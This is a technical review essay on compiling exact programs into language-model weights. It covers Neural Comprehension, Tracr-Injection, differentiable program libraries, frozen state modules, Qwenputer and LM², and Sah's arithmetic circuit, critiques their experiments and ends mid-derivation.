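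The fusion of host and module is not trained. The paper introduces the combination rule as a way "to perform gradient update", but the rule has no parameters to learn. Tracr sets the module's weights and a handwritten condition sets the switch, so Vergara-Browne and Soto are right to describe the routing as handcrafted. Weng and colleagues did fine-tune the T5 hosts on task examples, while GLM-130B and the GPT models kept their weights and got examples in the prompt.

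The host does have some influence over when the module acts, because it can produce the "=" itself. In a word problem, it picks out the numbers, chooses an operation and writes the left side of an equation, and the module supplies the right side. If the host gets the left side wrong, an exact module doesn't help. The appendix has an accidental illustration. Joan found 65466345746884996 seashells, Jessica found 38551966020636213, and the question is how many they found together. The sample output subtracts the second number from the first. (The printed difference has also lost its final digit, which may just be a copying error.)

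### Getting a language model to write the programs

Each module needs a RASP program, and few people know RASP, so Weng and colleagues' tool, AutoCoNN, has a language model write the programs. The user supplies an instruction in English, a vocabulary, and one or two examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The prompt also contains 24 example programs with comments. GPT-3.5 then writes 20 candidate programs, sampled with enough randomness to make them differ. AutoCoNN compiles the candidates, runs them on the user's examples and keeps the one that does best.

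The table shows how many of the 20 candidates were correct, along with the time a trained engineer needed to write the same program.

| Module | Correct candidates out of 20 | Engineer's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 17 | 0.2 hours |
| Reverse | 15 | 0.5 hours |
| Last letter | 13 | 0.5 hours |
| Parity | 8 | 1 hour |
| Addition | 0 | 48 hours |
| Subtraction | 0 | 48 hours |

AutoCoNN worked for programs that an engineer could write in an hour or less and failed for the two that took days. The failures probably reflect GPT-3.5's limits more than the method's, since a later AI system rebuilt Percepta's whole interpreter.

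The filter is a more lasting weakness. The sample task on the model card is to output the last letter of a word, with two examples: "abc" should give "ccc" and "bd" should give "dd" (one copy of the answer for each position). A program that outputs the letter latest in the alphabet would pass both checks but get "ba" wrong. This is the same problem as Kripke's quus, except that here the examples select a program instead of training a network. The English instruction makes this mistake less likely, and a user can read the program that AutoCoNN selects, which is an advantage over a trained network. But a compiled module is correct only if its program is, and passing two examples is weak evidence of that. Weng and colleagues say that AutoCoNN built most of the modules in the paper, so this filter helped determine those modules' weights.

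### Flat accuracy up to length 40

The main experiment compares Neural Comprehension with models that learn from examples. The four tasks are parity, reversal, addition and subtraction, with 1,000 test problems at each length from 1 to 40. (For addition, the appendix gives a range of 3 to 30 for some baselines.) The baselines saw only problems of length 10 to 20, so the other lengths test whether they can generalise.

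For the arithmetic tasks, "length" means the length of the whole expression, including the sign, so "15673+3186" has length 10. The training range of 10 to 20 corresponds to numbers of roughly 4 to 10 digits, and length 40 means numbers of 20 and 19 digits. Weng and colleagues use the same definition in the plot that motivates their work, where length 30 means numbers of 15 and 14 digits.

The fine-tuned T5 models had 99,000 training examples at each length, or about 1.1 million per task. They did well within the training range and worse on both shorter and longer problems. Weng and colleagues also trained T5-large on up to 15 million examples, which barely changed its accuracy outside the range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given eight solved examples in the prompt, were good at short problems but unreliable beyond a length of about 10. Two methods that get GPT-3.5 to write out its working, one of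 them with explicit carries, were much more accurate at long lengths, though they need many more tokens. Neural Comprehension's accuracy was close to perfect at every length.

One of the eight subtraction examples printed in the appendix wrongly gives 6050330002 − 211065324 as 393967676. The correct answer is 5839264678. If the prompt contained the same error, it may have slightly hurt the GPT baselines. The printed answer is correct for 605033000, so the first number probably has an extra 2 typed at the end.

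The module contains a program for subtraction, and a correct program is as accurate at length 40 as at length 10, so it's hard to see the flat curve as a result about learning or generalisation. A line of Python that subtracts two numbers would produce the same curve. The term "out-of-distribution" also means little for a module that had no training distribution. The module started with the rule, while the baselines had to infer it from examples, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of being given the rule.

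The curve does show that the compiled network executes its program without serious rounding errors or bugs on random problems, and that the switch came on when it should. However, the tests only use inputs the modules can handle. All four modules have a window of 40 positions, and the tests cover every length up to that limit but none beyond it. The addition module only handles natural numbers, and the subtraction module also requires the first number to be the larger one, so the test generator swaps the two if necessary.

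Random problems also hardly test repeated carries, the most delicate part of the addition module. An incoming carry passes through a column only if the column's digits total exactly 9, which happens for one random pair in ten, so a thousand random sums will almost never include a carry that passes through six columns in a row. Reading the carry program gives better grounds for trusting the module on 999999 + 1 than the benchmark does.

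Weng and colleagues conclude that their system gives language models "true symbolic comprehension", but the experiment doesn't support this for the host. The combined system subtracts correctly, as a person with a calculator does. But the host's weights contain nothing new about subtraction, and with the switch off the host would give 148843 again. On these four tasks, the host gained no ability that holds beyond familiar inputs.

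### Coin flips and last letters

Two further tasks required more of the host. In one, a coin starts heads up, several named people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. In the appendix's example, Devin flips the coin, Maxwell doesn't, and James and Kenneth both do. The host must convert this into "1011". The parity module then outputs 1, meaning an odd number of flips, so the coin is tails up. The other task is to join the last letters of the names in a list, so "Elias Earnest Milton" gives "stn".

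Weng and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on 1,500 examples of each task, with and without the module, and measured accuracy every five training steps. The models with a module learned faster and were almost always more accurate. This makes sense because a host with the parity module only has to learn to translate sentences into digits, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned model also has to learn to judge whether the count is odd. This result is better evidence than the flat curve that a compiled module can help a language model, since the host had to prepare the module's input from English text.

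It is only weak evidence, though, that either system has a general rule. The training and test problems all had two, three or four flips, which allow only 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 patterns of flipping and not flipping. With 500 training examples for each length, every pattern almost certainly appeared many times in training, and only the names in the test problems were new. A model could get full marks by memorising 28 answers. Problems with ten flips would have tested the host's half of the job properly, because the parity module could certainly have handled them, but the host might have failed to keep track of its position in the list.

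These experiments also limit the paper's claim that the method "does not rely on training data". The claim applies to the module, but the host needed 1,500 task examples to learn when and how to use it. When a problem is stated in ordinary language, this learned behavior is what has to handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Several modules at once

If each module covers one operation, a useful system would need many of them, so it matters whether they interfere with each other. Weng and colleagues attached modules to a host model, singly and in combination, and grouped them by relevance to the task. Relevant modules raised accuracy, and adding more of them raised it further, while irrelevant modules rarely lowered it. They tried up to five modules and suggest that, in theory, a model could hold tens of thousands.

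The good result for irrelevant modules follows mostly from the design. While a module's switch is off, it has no effect on the output, so the host's behaviour is exactly preserved. The only risk is that the switch comes on at the wrong time. A handwritten trigger such as "=" could cause this fairly often in ordinary text, for example in computer code, where many equals signs don't mark a sum to be computed. The experiments on combining modules used symbolic and arithmetic reasoning tasks, which are poorly suited to revealing this kind of mistake.

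With thousands of modules, the triggers would be the main problem. If two modules switch on at the same point, each puts a 1 in the combined list, and equation 1 includes no rule for choosing between them. Somebody would have to write conditions that never overlap, or train a gate to choose. A trained gate would need examples and could be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which is the weakness compiling was supposed to avoid.

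### The argument about gradients

Weng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for expecting their method to work. It starts from research suggesting that when a transformer learns from examples in its prompt, it does something similar to gradient descent on a small internal model. For tasks that follow a rule, they argue, the gradients derived from examples are poor, and a compiled module supplies better ones. They write the loss for a linear regression and split it into two cases:

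$$L = \begin{cases} \lVert y - \beta_1^\top x \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a text problem} \\ \lVert y - \beta_2^\top x \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a rule problem} \end{cases}$$

The gradient then splits in the same way, with the host responsible for $\beta_1$ and the module for $\beta_2$. The paper argues that the module provides "an optimal gradient" for rule problems because it minimises the loss on them.

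This doesn't work as an explanation. In the combination rule, $\beta$ was a switch with the value 0 or 1, and here it is a vector of regression weights, so the regression doesn't describe the system they built. And if the module is already exact, then $y = \beta_2^\top x$, and the gradient for a single answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_2} = -2\,(y - \beta_2^\top x)\,x = 0$$

An exact module needs no "optimal gradient" because it has nothing to learn. Its weights are also fixed, so a gradient would not change them.

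The host doesn't get a better gradient from the module either. When the switch is on, the module's score of 1 is higher than every host score, so a small change to the host's weights doesn't change the output token. A training signal that depended on that token would be zero for the host. The module's answer does become part of the text and can influence what the host produces next, as Weng and colleagues say, but digits from any source would have the same effect once the host read them. The simpler explanation of the results is that the module replaced the host's unreliable answers with the output of a correct program.

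### Would ordinary code do the same job?

Vergara-Browne and Soto ask what advantage a module has over executing external code if handwritten rules decide when it takes over. An ordinary calculator behind the same "=" trigger should produce the same digits as the addition module. It would also accept longer numbers, negative numbers and decimals, and it would not need 51.8 million parameters to add columns.

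Before Vergara-Browne and Soto published this objection in 2025, Weng and colleagues had already argued that compiled modules are better than external tools. Two of their arguments are relevant to the objection.

One argument for compiled modules is that some models can't write code well enough to use a tool. The evidence is a comparison with PAL, a method in which the language model writes a Python program for each problem and a computer runs it. GLM-130B had seen relatively little code in training, and on word problems with large numbers it did worse with PAL than with its own written reasoning. With compiled addition and subtraction modules, it improved. This is a fair point against PAL, but the advantage comes from how the host model hands over the problem, not from what does the calculation. Writing "a − b =" is easier than writing a program, and a calculator with the same trigger would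 benefit just as much. The experiment changed both the handover and the method of calculation, so it can't show that the compiled weights helped.

The other argument is that the combined system is a neural network throughout, which would make it differentiable. Training a model to use an ordinary calculator usually requires examples of the right calls, because the error in the final answer can't flow back through the calculator. If the error could flow back through a module, the host might learn what to send to it from correct answers alone. Neural Comprehension as published doesn't allow this. The host passes discrete symbols to the module, the switch is either on or off, and the system picks the top-scoring token. Each of these steps blocks the gradient. A version with a soft switch and a continuous connection between host and module might allow it, but the host would then be learning from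 data again, with no guarantee that it would use the module correctly on new inputs.

The objection seems correct for Neural Comprehension as built. A module might still have practical advantages, such as keeping all the computation in one kind of software, but the released version requires its own Python package and a special wrapper for the task.

Weng and colleagues also list the separation into distinct modules as a limitation of their work and say that a single dense network would be more desirable. They suggest copying compiled weights into part of a language model before pretraining and keeping those weights fixed while the rest of the model learns. Training could then lead the host to develop its own way of feeding the module and reading its results, and no one would have to write a trigger.

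## Training experiments: teaching a model to imitate or use compiled programs

Neural Comprehension kept its compiled modules outside the host model, so the host's own weights gained no new operations. Later experiments used training to connect the two more closely. The host can learn either to reproduce a compiled program's internal states in its own layers or to send inputs to a fixed compiled module. Both approaches need training examples again, and much depends on whether those examples must teach the computation itself or only how to use the module.

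### How Tracr-Injection copies a program

Vergara-Browne and Soto wrote RASP programs for three tasks and compiled them with Tracr. One program adds numbers of up to three digits, another counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and the third recognises *Shuffle-Dyck* strings, in which each type of bracket must balance but different types can overlap, so "[(])" is valid but "[(]" isn't.

Every entry in the compiled transformer's residual stream has a known meaning, such as how many "(" have appeared so far. During training, GPT-2-large and the compiled transformer process the same problem. A linear map $W$ shrinks GPT-2's vector after layer $i$, called $h_i$, to the size of the compiled model's vector $c_i$. The matching loss is

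$$1 - \cos(W h_i,\, c_i)$$

averaged over the compiled model's layers. It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusts both $W$ and GPT-2's weights to reduce this loss, so that GPT-2's early layers come to contain the program's variables in a form that a linear map can read.

The total loss has two more terms with the same weight. One is a task loss on the correct answer tokens, such as the 334 in "211 + 123 = 334". The other is the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text.

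None of this forces GPT-2 to use the copied variables. It could keep a faithful copy of the program's state in one part of its residual stream and work out the answer somewhere else. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto swap part of the vector between examples in a batch, just after the last matched layer. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that $W$ reads, and $a$ and $b$ are two examples in the batch, then example $a$ continues with

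$$h'_a = P h_a + (h_b - P h_b)$$

Suppose $a$ is "211 + 123 =" and $b$ is "305 + 48 =". After the swap, the vector for $a$ keeps its own copy of the program's variables, but everything else comes from $b$. If GPT-2 had stored its answer outside the matched directions, the later layers would get 353 instead of 334, and the task loss would penalise the mistake. Swapping in another example's activity instead of zeros also keeps the vector similar to what the later layers normally receive.

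Training used 80,000 batches of 12 task examples, or 960,000 examples per task, and took about ten hours on one GPU. Many addition problems must have appeared several times, although Vergara-Browne and Soto write that no example repeats. Their sums only use numbers up to 450, which gives about 200,000 different problems. The method still needs a normal fine-tuning set, and the compiled program provides extra guidance on top of it.

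### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with the same task loss and KL loss as Tracr-Injection, but without the matching loss or the swap. On new problems of the kind seen in training, it did slightly better than Tracr-Injection on all three tasks: 99.7% against 95.0% for addition, 99.8% against 99.2% for counting and 100.0% against 99.9% for Shuffle-Dyck. Unmodified GPT-2-large got at most 0.1% on any task. Vergara-Browne and Soto expected Tracr-Injection to do slightly worse here, because the matching loss and the swap restrict how GPT-2 can solve a task.

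Injection had small side effects. Perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) on Shakespeare's plays was 569.7 for the original model and between 569.9 and 572.4 after injection. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. But accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive went from 67.4% to 75.2% after the Shuffle-Dyck injection and to 64.0% after the counting one. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved this score by a few points. The improvement is probably an accident, since bracket matching has nothing to do with film reviews, but it means the model's behaviour changed on inputs unrelated to the task.

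For the out-of-distribution tests, Vergara-Browne and Soto also say which ones the compiled program itself could solve.

| Task | Test | Can the compiled program do it? | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Carries through every column, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
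| Shuffle-Dyck | Valid strings with the last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Up to triple length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | A new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Up to triple length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

If GPT-2 had learned the whole compiled program, it would have scored close to 100% on the four tests the program can solve, but it did so on only one. It also did very well on two Shuffle-Dyck tests that the program can't solve, so it can't have been executing the program exactly on those.

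The Shuffle-Dyck improvement still looks real, though each figure comes from a single training run. Matching the program's states probably trained GPT-2 to track each bracket type separately, which also helps on longer strings. A high score is also easier to get on this task because the answer is always yes or no, while addition and counting require an exact number. Random guessing gets half of a balanced test right, and in the test with the last bracket removed the answer is always "no", so a model biased towards "no" has an advantage.

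### Why copying the states did not copy the program

GPT-2 failed on four-digit sums and long strings of x's because the compiled model has no states for it to match at those lengths. The addition program stops at three digits and the counting program at 60 tokens. The RASP source code describes a more general rule, but GPT-2 was trained to match only one compiled version of it, running on training problems.

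The failure with z is more revealing. The compiled program counts x's and ignores every other character, so replacing y with z doesn't affect it. But every character in the training strings was an x or a y, so counting the x's always gave the same result as subtracting the number of y's from the length. GPT-2 could match the program's count variable perfectly by either method. When the string contains z's, the two methods give different results. It isn't clear what GPT-2 learned, but it depended on the y's. This is a case of Kripke's quus problem that involves internal states instead of answers.

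The matching loss also compares only values, so a layer can match the program's carry without computing it from the digits as the program does. GPT-2's early layers can use any information in the residual stream to produce the carry, because the swap only happens after the last matched layer. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest also training the host to reproduce the program's causal structure, so that changing one variable inside GPT-2 would change the later ones as it does in the program.

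Cosine similarity also penalizes an error in one variable only slightly when there are many variables. The Shuffle-Dyck program has 30 variables that Vergara-Browne and Soto can decode from the trained GPT-2. If each contributed equally to the vector and one were completely wrong, the cosine would be 29/30, for a loss of about 0.03. The task loss would penalize an error that changed the answer to a training problem, but not one that matters only for a rare kind of carry.

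Copying states gives the host much more information per example than the answer alone does, but only about the examples it sees. Shaw and colleagues found the same limit for training on intermediate steps.

### Training the host to call a fixed program

Training can't distort a program that stays in its compiled form. The host model only has to learn which program to run and what inputs to give it. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) call this the parsing/selection problem in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*. They attached a small computer, with memory, registers and a library of compiled programs, to Meta's Llama 3.2. The computer runs just before the model's last layer, which turns the computer's result into an answer.

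Unlike Neural Comprehension as published, this system is differentiable from the answer back to the host, because every value is a set of probabilities instead of a discrete symbol. Suppose the host gives the first number as 2 with 90% probability and 3 with 10%, and the second number as 4 with certainty. The addition table then returns 6 with 90% probability and 7 with 10%. If the right answer is 7, training can raise the probability of 3, even without a label for the first number. The choice of program is also differentiable, because all the library programs run and the output mixes their results according to the probabilities the host assigned them.

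In a small test, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained a tiny transformer from scratch on 45,151 examples such as "Add 3 and 4", with only the answers as supervision. It used the calculator correctly on 99.2% of test problems after 62 passes through the data and on all of them after 132. Llama 3.2 1B reached perfect accuracy within nine passes. So a host can learn to use a compiled module from correct answers alone. Weng and colleagues had suggested this as an advantage of modules over ordinary tools but hadn't tested it.

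However, this calculator is a lookup table for the numbers 0 to 127 (a second version went up to 255). A perfect score means Llama learned to map number words and symbols to the right table entries, including in combinations it hadn't seen. The experiment doesn't test longer numbers, because the table has no entries for them.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also tried replacing the table with a differentiable version of an adding circuit, which works on binary numbers of any size but was harder to train with. They suggest training the host with a table and, once the host sends the right inputs, swapping in the circuit or even an ordinary calculator. This plan is sensible, but if the final system uses an ordinary calculator, the compiled module would only have been a training aid.

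Sorting was much harder. Although the library contained a correct insertion sort, the fine-tuned model correctly sorted 36.5% of 8-letter strings, 35.0% of 10-letter strings and 33.4% of 12-letter strings. One likely cause is tokenisation, since a single token can contain several letters, which the host must spell out for the computer. Another is that insertion sort often takes hundreds of instructions, and small uncertainties compound when every value is a probability. If each step kept 99% of the probability on the right value, only about 13% would be left after 200 steps. The test doesn't separate these causes, but checking the string that reaches the sorting program could.

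A simpler experiment shows that training may not find the right way to use a correct program, even through a minimal interface. A network with one layer before the computer and one after it had to pass two numbers to a Fibonacci program, which repeatedly adds the last two numbers in a sequence. Saldyt and Kambhampati expected accuracy to fall as the number of additions rose, but with numbers below 128 it was 93.1% at a depth of three, 46.4% at four and 99.8% at five. They attribute the drop at depth four to some statistical trap in the data, and a larger dataset raised accuracy there to 89.4%.

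In the Llama experiments, training kept the compiled programs fixed but changed all of Llama's own weights. All the tests were on algorithmic tasks, so the effect on Llama's ordinary writing is unknown.

### Frozen modules that keep track of state

In *A Tool in the Forward Pass*, Granitzer, Zerhoudi and colleagues (2026) placed the fixed part inside the host's layers. As Rivadeneira Quintero describes it, their system adds a frozen tape module, a memory with exact update rules, to the host, Gemma 3 1B. Around it, they train a writer that passes information from the host to the tape, a reader that brings the result back, and a gate that controls whether the module acts.

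They tested it on an object-tracking task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. Three, five or seven people each hold an object and swap in pairs, and the task is to work out which object one of them has at the end. The system solved all 750 public problems, 250 for each group size.

On this task, a model trained without an exact module can do much worse. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that learns a small change to the weights) on object tracking in the same host. It got 100% of new problems right with three objects, but only 24.8% with five and 15.6% with seven, where guessing would give 20% and about 14%. The two systems had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A LoRA in Qwen2.5-1.5B did far better, getting 86.4% with five objects and 80.9% with seven, so how much an exact module helps depends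 a lot on the host.

The perfect score is good evidence that the trained writer and reader work on problems in the benchmark's format. A tape could in principle track thousands of swaps, but the public problems don't test that, or whether the writer can handle the same events described in different words.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) also freezes the language model and divides the work similarly. The model reads one event at a time, usually correctly, and an "exact-state layer" combines the events. This division matters most for long inputs. When ten language models read five documents with 1,000 room swaps each, using only their own reasoning, three solved all five documents and five solved at most one. But an exact layer also carries forward any misread swap, so the reading has to be extremely reliable. If the model read each event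 with 99.9% accuracy, only about 37% of 1,000-event documents would be free of reading errors.

Accuracy can depend heavily on how the system reads the host model's hidden states. In *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, Dhanraj (2026) converts hidden states into structured vectors, runs a symbolic algorithm on them and converts the result back. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (2026) compares two encoders for the first conversion, on three-digit arithmetic with varied question wording and little training data. Average accuracy was 53.6% with a linear encoder and 93.1% with a small transformer. The transformer encoder can combine information from several tokens, which helps when the numbers appear in different places.

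### When training also shapes the rest of the host

In Papailiopoulos (2026), *Weight-Space Micromachines*, AI agents wrote modules for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) then continued with the modules attached. The resulting model scored 80% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, compared with 68% for reinforcement learning alone. The gains were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard (60% against 54%) and on the instruction-following test IFEval (48% against 46%).

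These results suggest that written modules and training can complement each other, but they don't isolate the effect of an exact calculator. The modules also include a mistake detector and a memory that lets the model retry a problem and vote on the answer, and retrying can improve accuracy without any new rule.

Rafiuddin and Khan (2026), in *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers*, fix much less in advance, adding only basic operations to a transformer (assign a value, add, compare and branch). A trained selector picks the operation at each step, using a method that makes nearly discrete choices while still letting gradients through. They prove that the model can simulate any program with a limited number of steps. But the model has to learn the rule by finding the sequence of operations during training, so only the individual operations are exact.

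### Program-as-Weights trains the compiler

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "compiler" differently, to mean a trained language model with 4 billion parameters. A user describes a function in English, such as "classify if this is urgent", and the compiler produces a LoRA for a small frozen model, which then carries out the function.

An untrained copy of the same language model first rewrites the description and adds a few examples. The trained compiler reads both versions and outputs a set of mixing coefficients $\alpha_n$. Each of the two matrices in a LoRA is a weighted sum of 64 shared matrices, for example

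$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n A_n$$

The shared matrices are also learned. For the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the resulting LoRA has about 38.5 million parameters. The compiler predicts which weights are likely to work, based on other functions it was trained on. Unlike Tracr, it does not derive any weights from the exact logic of a program.

That training took a dataset of 10 million examples, which GPT-5.2 generated from descriptions in over 800 categories. A new function then needs only a description, so the cost in data per function is low once the compiler exists. The methods differ in what their examples have to teach:

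| Method | What stays fixed | What training changes | Examples | What the examples teach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto) | The compiled model that GPT-2 copies | All of GPT-2-large | 960,000 per task | An approximation of the rule |
| Differentiable library (Saldyt and Kambhampati) | The programs | All of Llama 3.2 | Problems in English with answers | The interface |
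| Frozen tape module (Granitzer and colleagues) | The tape's rules | Writer, reader and gate | Enough to train those three parts | The interface |
| Program-as-Weights (Zhang and colleagues) | The small model that runs the function | The compiler | 10 million in total, then a description per function | How to turn descriptions into weights |

On descriptions not in the training data, the small model with a generated LoRA gave exactly the right output 73.8% of the time. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 68.7% with a prompt, and the small model without a LoRA scored 9.8%. The advantage disappeared on 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, where the small model with a generated LoRA scored 50.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 51.9%.

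An error rate of a quarter or more would be unacceptable for column addition, but Zhang and colleagues designed the system for tasks that people can't easily state as exact rules, such as repairing badly formatted data. They also had a language model write ordinary Python for 100 of the descriptions and tested each program on four inputs. For 33 descriptions, the Python failed on all four inputs, and Program-as-Weights got 63.6% of those inputs right. A trained approximation is a reasonable choice for functions like these, which may have no correct program to compile. Training a network to approximate addition, however, gives up exactness, the main advantage of having the rule.

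## Ablation studies: exact circuits compiled into pretrained weights

In October and November 2026, developers got exact circuits running inside ordinary pretrained models (the hosts) without training the hosts. Some put compiled layers in front of the host and gave those layers their own tokens. Sah tried the harder task of running a circuit alongside the host's own computation, on the same digits that the host reads. Sah also removed parts of the circuit one at a time (an ablation study) to find out which ones it needs.

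### A processor in front of Qwen

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a working processor in its weights. The processor is a 32-bit core for RISC-V, an open instruction set that real chips use, and it takes up 11 new layers in front of Qwen's 32. A compiler calculated every weight in the new layers from a circuit description of the processor. Qwen's own weights did not change.

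A processor needs memory that it can overwrite. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, in which each head keeps a table of numbers $S$. At every token the head updates the table:

$$S_t = \alpha S_{t-1} + \beta\, k\,(v - \alpha S_{t-1}^\top k)^\top$$

The key $k$ determines where the head writes, and $v$ is the new value. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old table is kept, and $\beta$ sets how far the new value replaces the old one. Agrawal fixes both at 1 and uses one-hot keys, so each key selects a single row. Suppose row 3 holds a 5 and the head writes a 9 there. The bracket is 9 − 5 = 4, so the head adds 4 to row 3, which then holds exactly 9. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would hold 7. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a stored 5 would fade to about 1.7 after ten tokens.

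The processor runs while the model generates tokens. To write to memory, it produces one token naming the row and another carrying the value, and a further token ends the instruction. Park (2026), in *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델*, cites measurements of 1.0 to 1.55 tokens per instruction for C programs. Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error and without correction from a reference machine.

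Qwen outputs a calculation request in the tool-call format it learned in training, and the compiled layers write the response. This still requires an outside software driver, which loads the processor's basic program into the DeltaNet tables and hides the processor's tokens from Qwen's layers but does none of the arithmetic.

On 40 large multiplications, unmodified Qwen got 22 right, Qwenputer 39, and Qwen with an ordinary Python tool 40. On 40 large divisions the scores were 29, 39 and 38. The processor is probably not to blame for the missed problems, since Qwen can also write the wrong request or miscopy the result. (Agrawal's chart also has a perfect score on NUPA, a benchmark of number handling, but Park points out that this came from an earlier version with a different processor.)

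Qwen can now use a calculator by writing text, but its own layers calculate no better than before. This way of calling the calculator is better than Neural Comprehension's, because Qwen generates the request itself instead of relying on a handwritten rule to detect an equals sign.

The compiler has already been reused. Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig prompted Claude Opus 5.5 to put the processor of a Nintendo Entertainment System into the same host, which can now run Super Mario Bros, though very slowly.

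### Thresholds that stay exact in 16 bits

Agrawal's QwenPU adds a vector unit to the processor to do many multiplications at once. It can run a C program that implements a story-writing language model with 260,000 parameters, but each story token takes about 53,000 host tokens, or roughly 25,000 per character.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, wanted to avoid this overhead. They used QwenPU's compiler to turn the neurons of a small story generator directly into layers of the host, so that one host token produces one character. Each neuron has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether its input sum $z$ has reached a threshold $t$. The compiler builds this from the same two ReLU units as in Loom:

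$$[z \ge t] = \text{ReLU}(z - t + 1) - \text{ReLU}(z - t)$$

With a threshold of 5, a sum of 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. The difficulty is keeping the sums exact in the host's number format.

Qwen uses bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every integer up to 256 but only the even ones between 256 and 512. If $z$ is 261 and the threshold is 5, the two units should give 257 − 256 = 1. But 257 rounds to 256, so the result is 0, and the neuron stays off although its input is far above the threshold.

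The compiler can instead test for $z < t$, which involves large numbers when $z$ is small rather than when it is large. If $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the largest number is $u - t + 1$ in the original test and $t - \ell$ in the mirrored one. These add up to $u - \ell + 1$, so if the range $u - \ell$ is at most 511, at least one of them is no larger than 256 and the corresponding test is exact.

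Chawla and Dhiman trained their generator to respect this limit. Each neuron in its first layer adds up 24 integers between −7 and 7, so the sums span a range of 336. In later hidden layers, each neuron has at most 500 non-zero weights, all 1 or −1, and its inputs are 0 or 1. The compiled version exactly reproduced 300-character runs of the original integer model, both alone and after a conversation.

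"Exactly" has a narrower meaning here than it does for addition. The generator learned from 50 million characters of text from children's stories, so no rule defines its correct output. The compiler faithfully copied a trained approximation, and the stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences.

### How the extra layers stay silent

LM² adds 8,192 vocabulary entries for the story generator, one for each combination of 64 characters and 128 positions. The 40 compiled layers process these tokens, while a flag makes Qwen's layers add nothing. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero, and another signal lowers the new tokens' scores to about minus one million so that Qwen never generates them.

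The type of token therefore determines whether the circuit acts, so no gate has to classify what a passage is about. A routing program does that earlier by comparing Qwen's scores for "yes" and "no" on whether the user wants a story. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, it chose correctly for 56 of 60 messages. All four mistakes produced unwanted stories, including one in response to a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

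The host changes slightly even when the module is silent. To make room for the module, the compiler widens Qwen's vectors with zeros and rescales its normalisation weights, and the rescaling introduces small rounding differences. Over 16 prompts, the KL divergence from the original model averaged 0.00067 for the smaller host and 0.00069 for Qwen3.5-4B. Even a divergence this small can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. With the smaller host, 15 of 16 continuations were identical to the original model's for 32 tokens, compared with only 11 for the larger one. For Qwenputer, *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) reports a divergence of 0.0006 against a noise floor of 0.0005, so the processor's effect on ordinary text is barely measurable.

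### Sah's circuit and the rescaling problem

Sah's circuit has to work at the same time as its host, whereas the compiled layers in Qwenputer and LM² take turns with theirs. In a prompt such as "68 + 57 =", the digits are ordinary text tokens, and the circuit processes them in the same layers that the host uses to process the sentence. Without a driver or a tool call, the circuit raises the score of the correct answer token after the equals sign and returns control to the host when the answer is complete.

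The host models were Qwen3.5-4B and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. The circuit adds and subtracts signed integers of up to six digits. It also multiplies two numbers if they have at most seven digits in total. In Granite, roughly the first quarter of the layers finds and collects the digits, the next half calculates, and the last quarter produces the output. Granite's tokenizer complicates the first step because its tokens can hold one to three digits, which gives 51 possible splits across numbers of one to six digits.

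The biggest obstacle is normalisation, which multiplies everything in a vector by a factor that the compiler can't know in advance. Sah's solution is to store a reference signal of 1 next to every number. If the number is 7 and normalisation multiplies the vector by 0.1, the circuit receives 0.7 and 0.1. Their ratio is still the original number:

$$\frac{7}{1} = \frac{0.7}{0.1} = 7$$

Transformers have no operation for division, so Sah builds one from neurons. In these hosts, an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU with $\text{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$. If $r$ is the reference and $v$ the number, both as they arrive after normalisation, then

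$$\frac{v}{r} \approx \frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \text{SiLU}\!\left(-e^{k\Delta} r\right)\left(-e^{k\Delta} v\right), \qquad \Delta = 0.55$$

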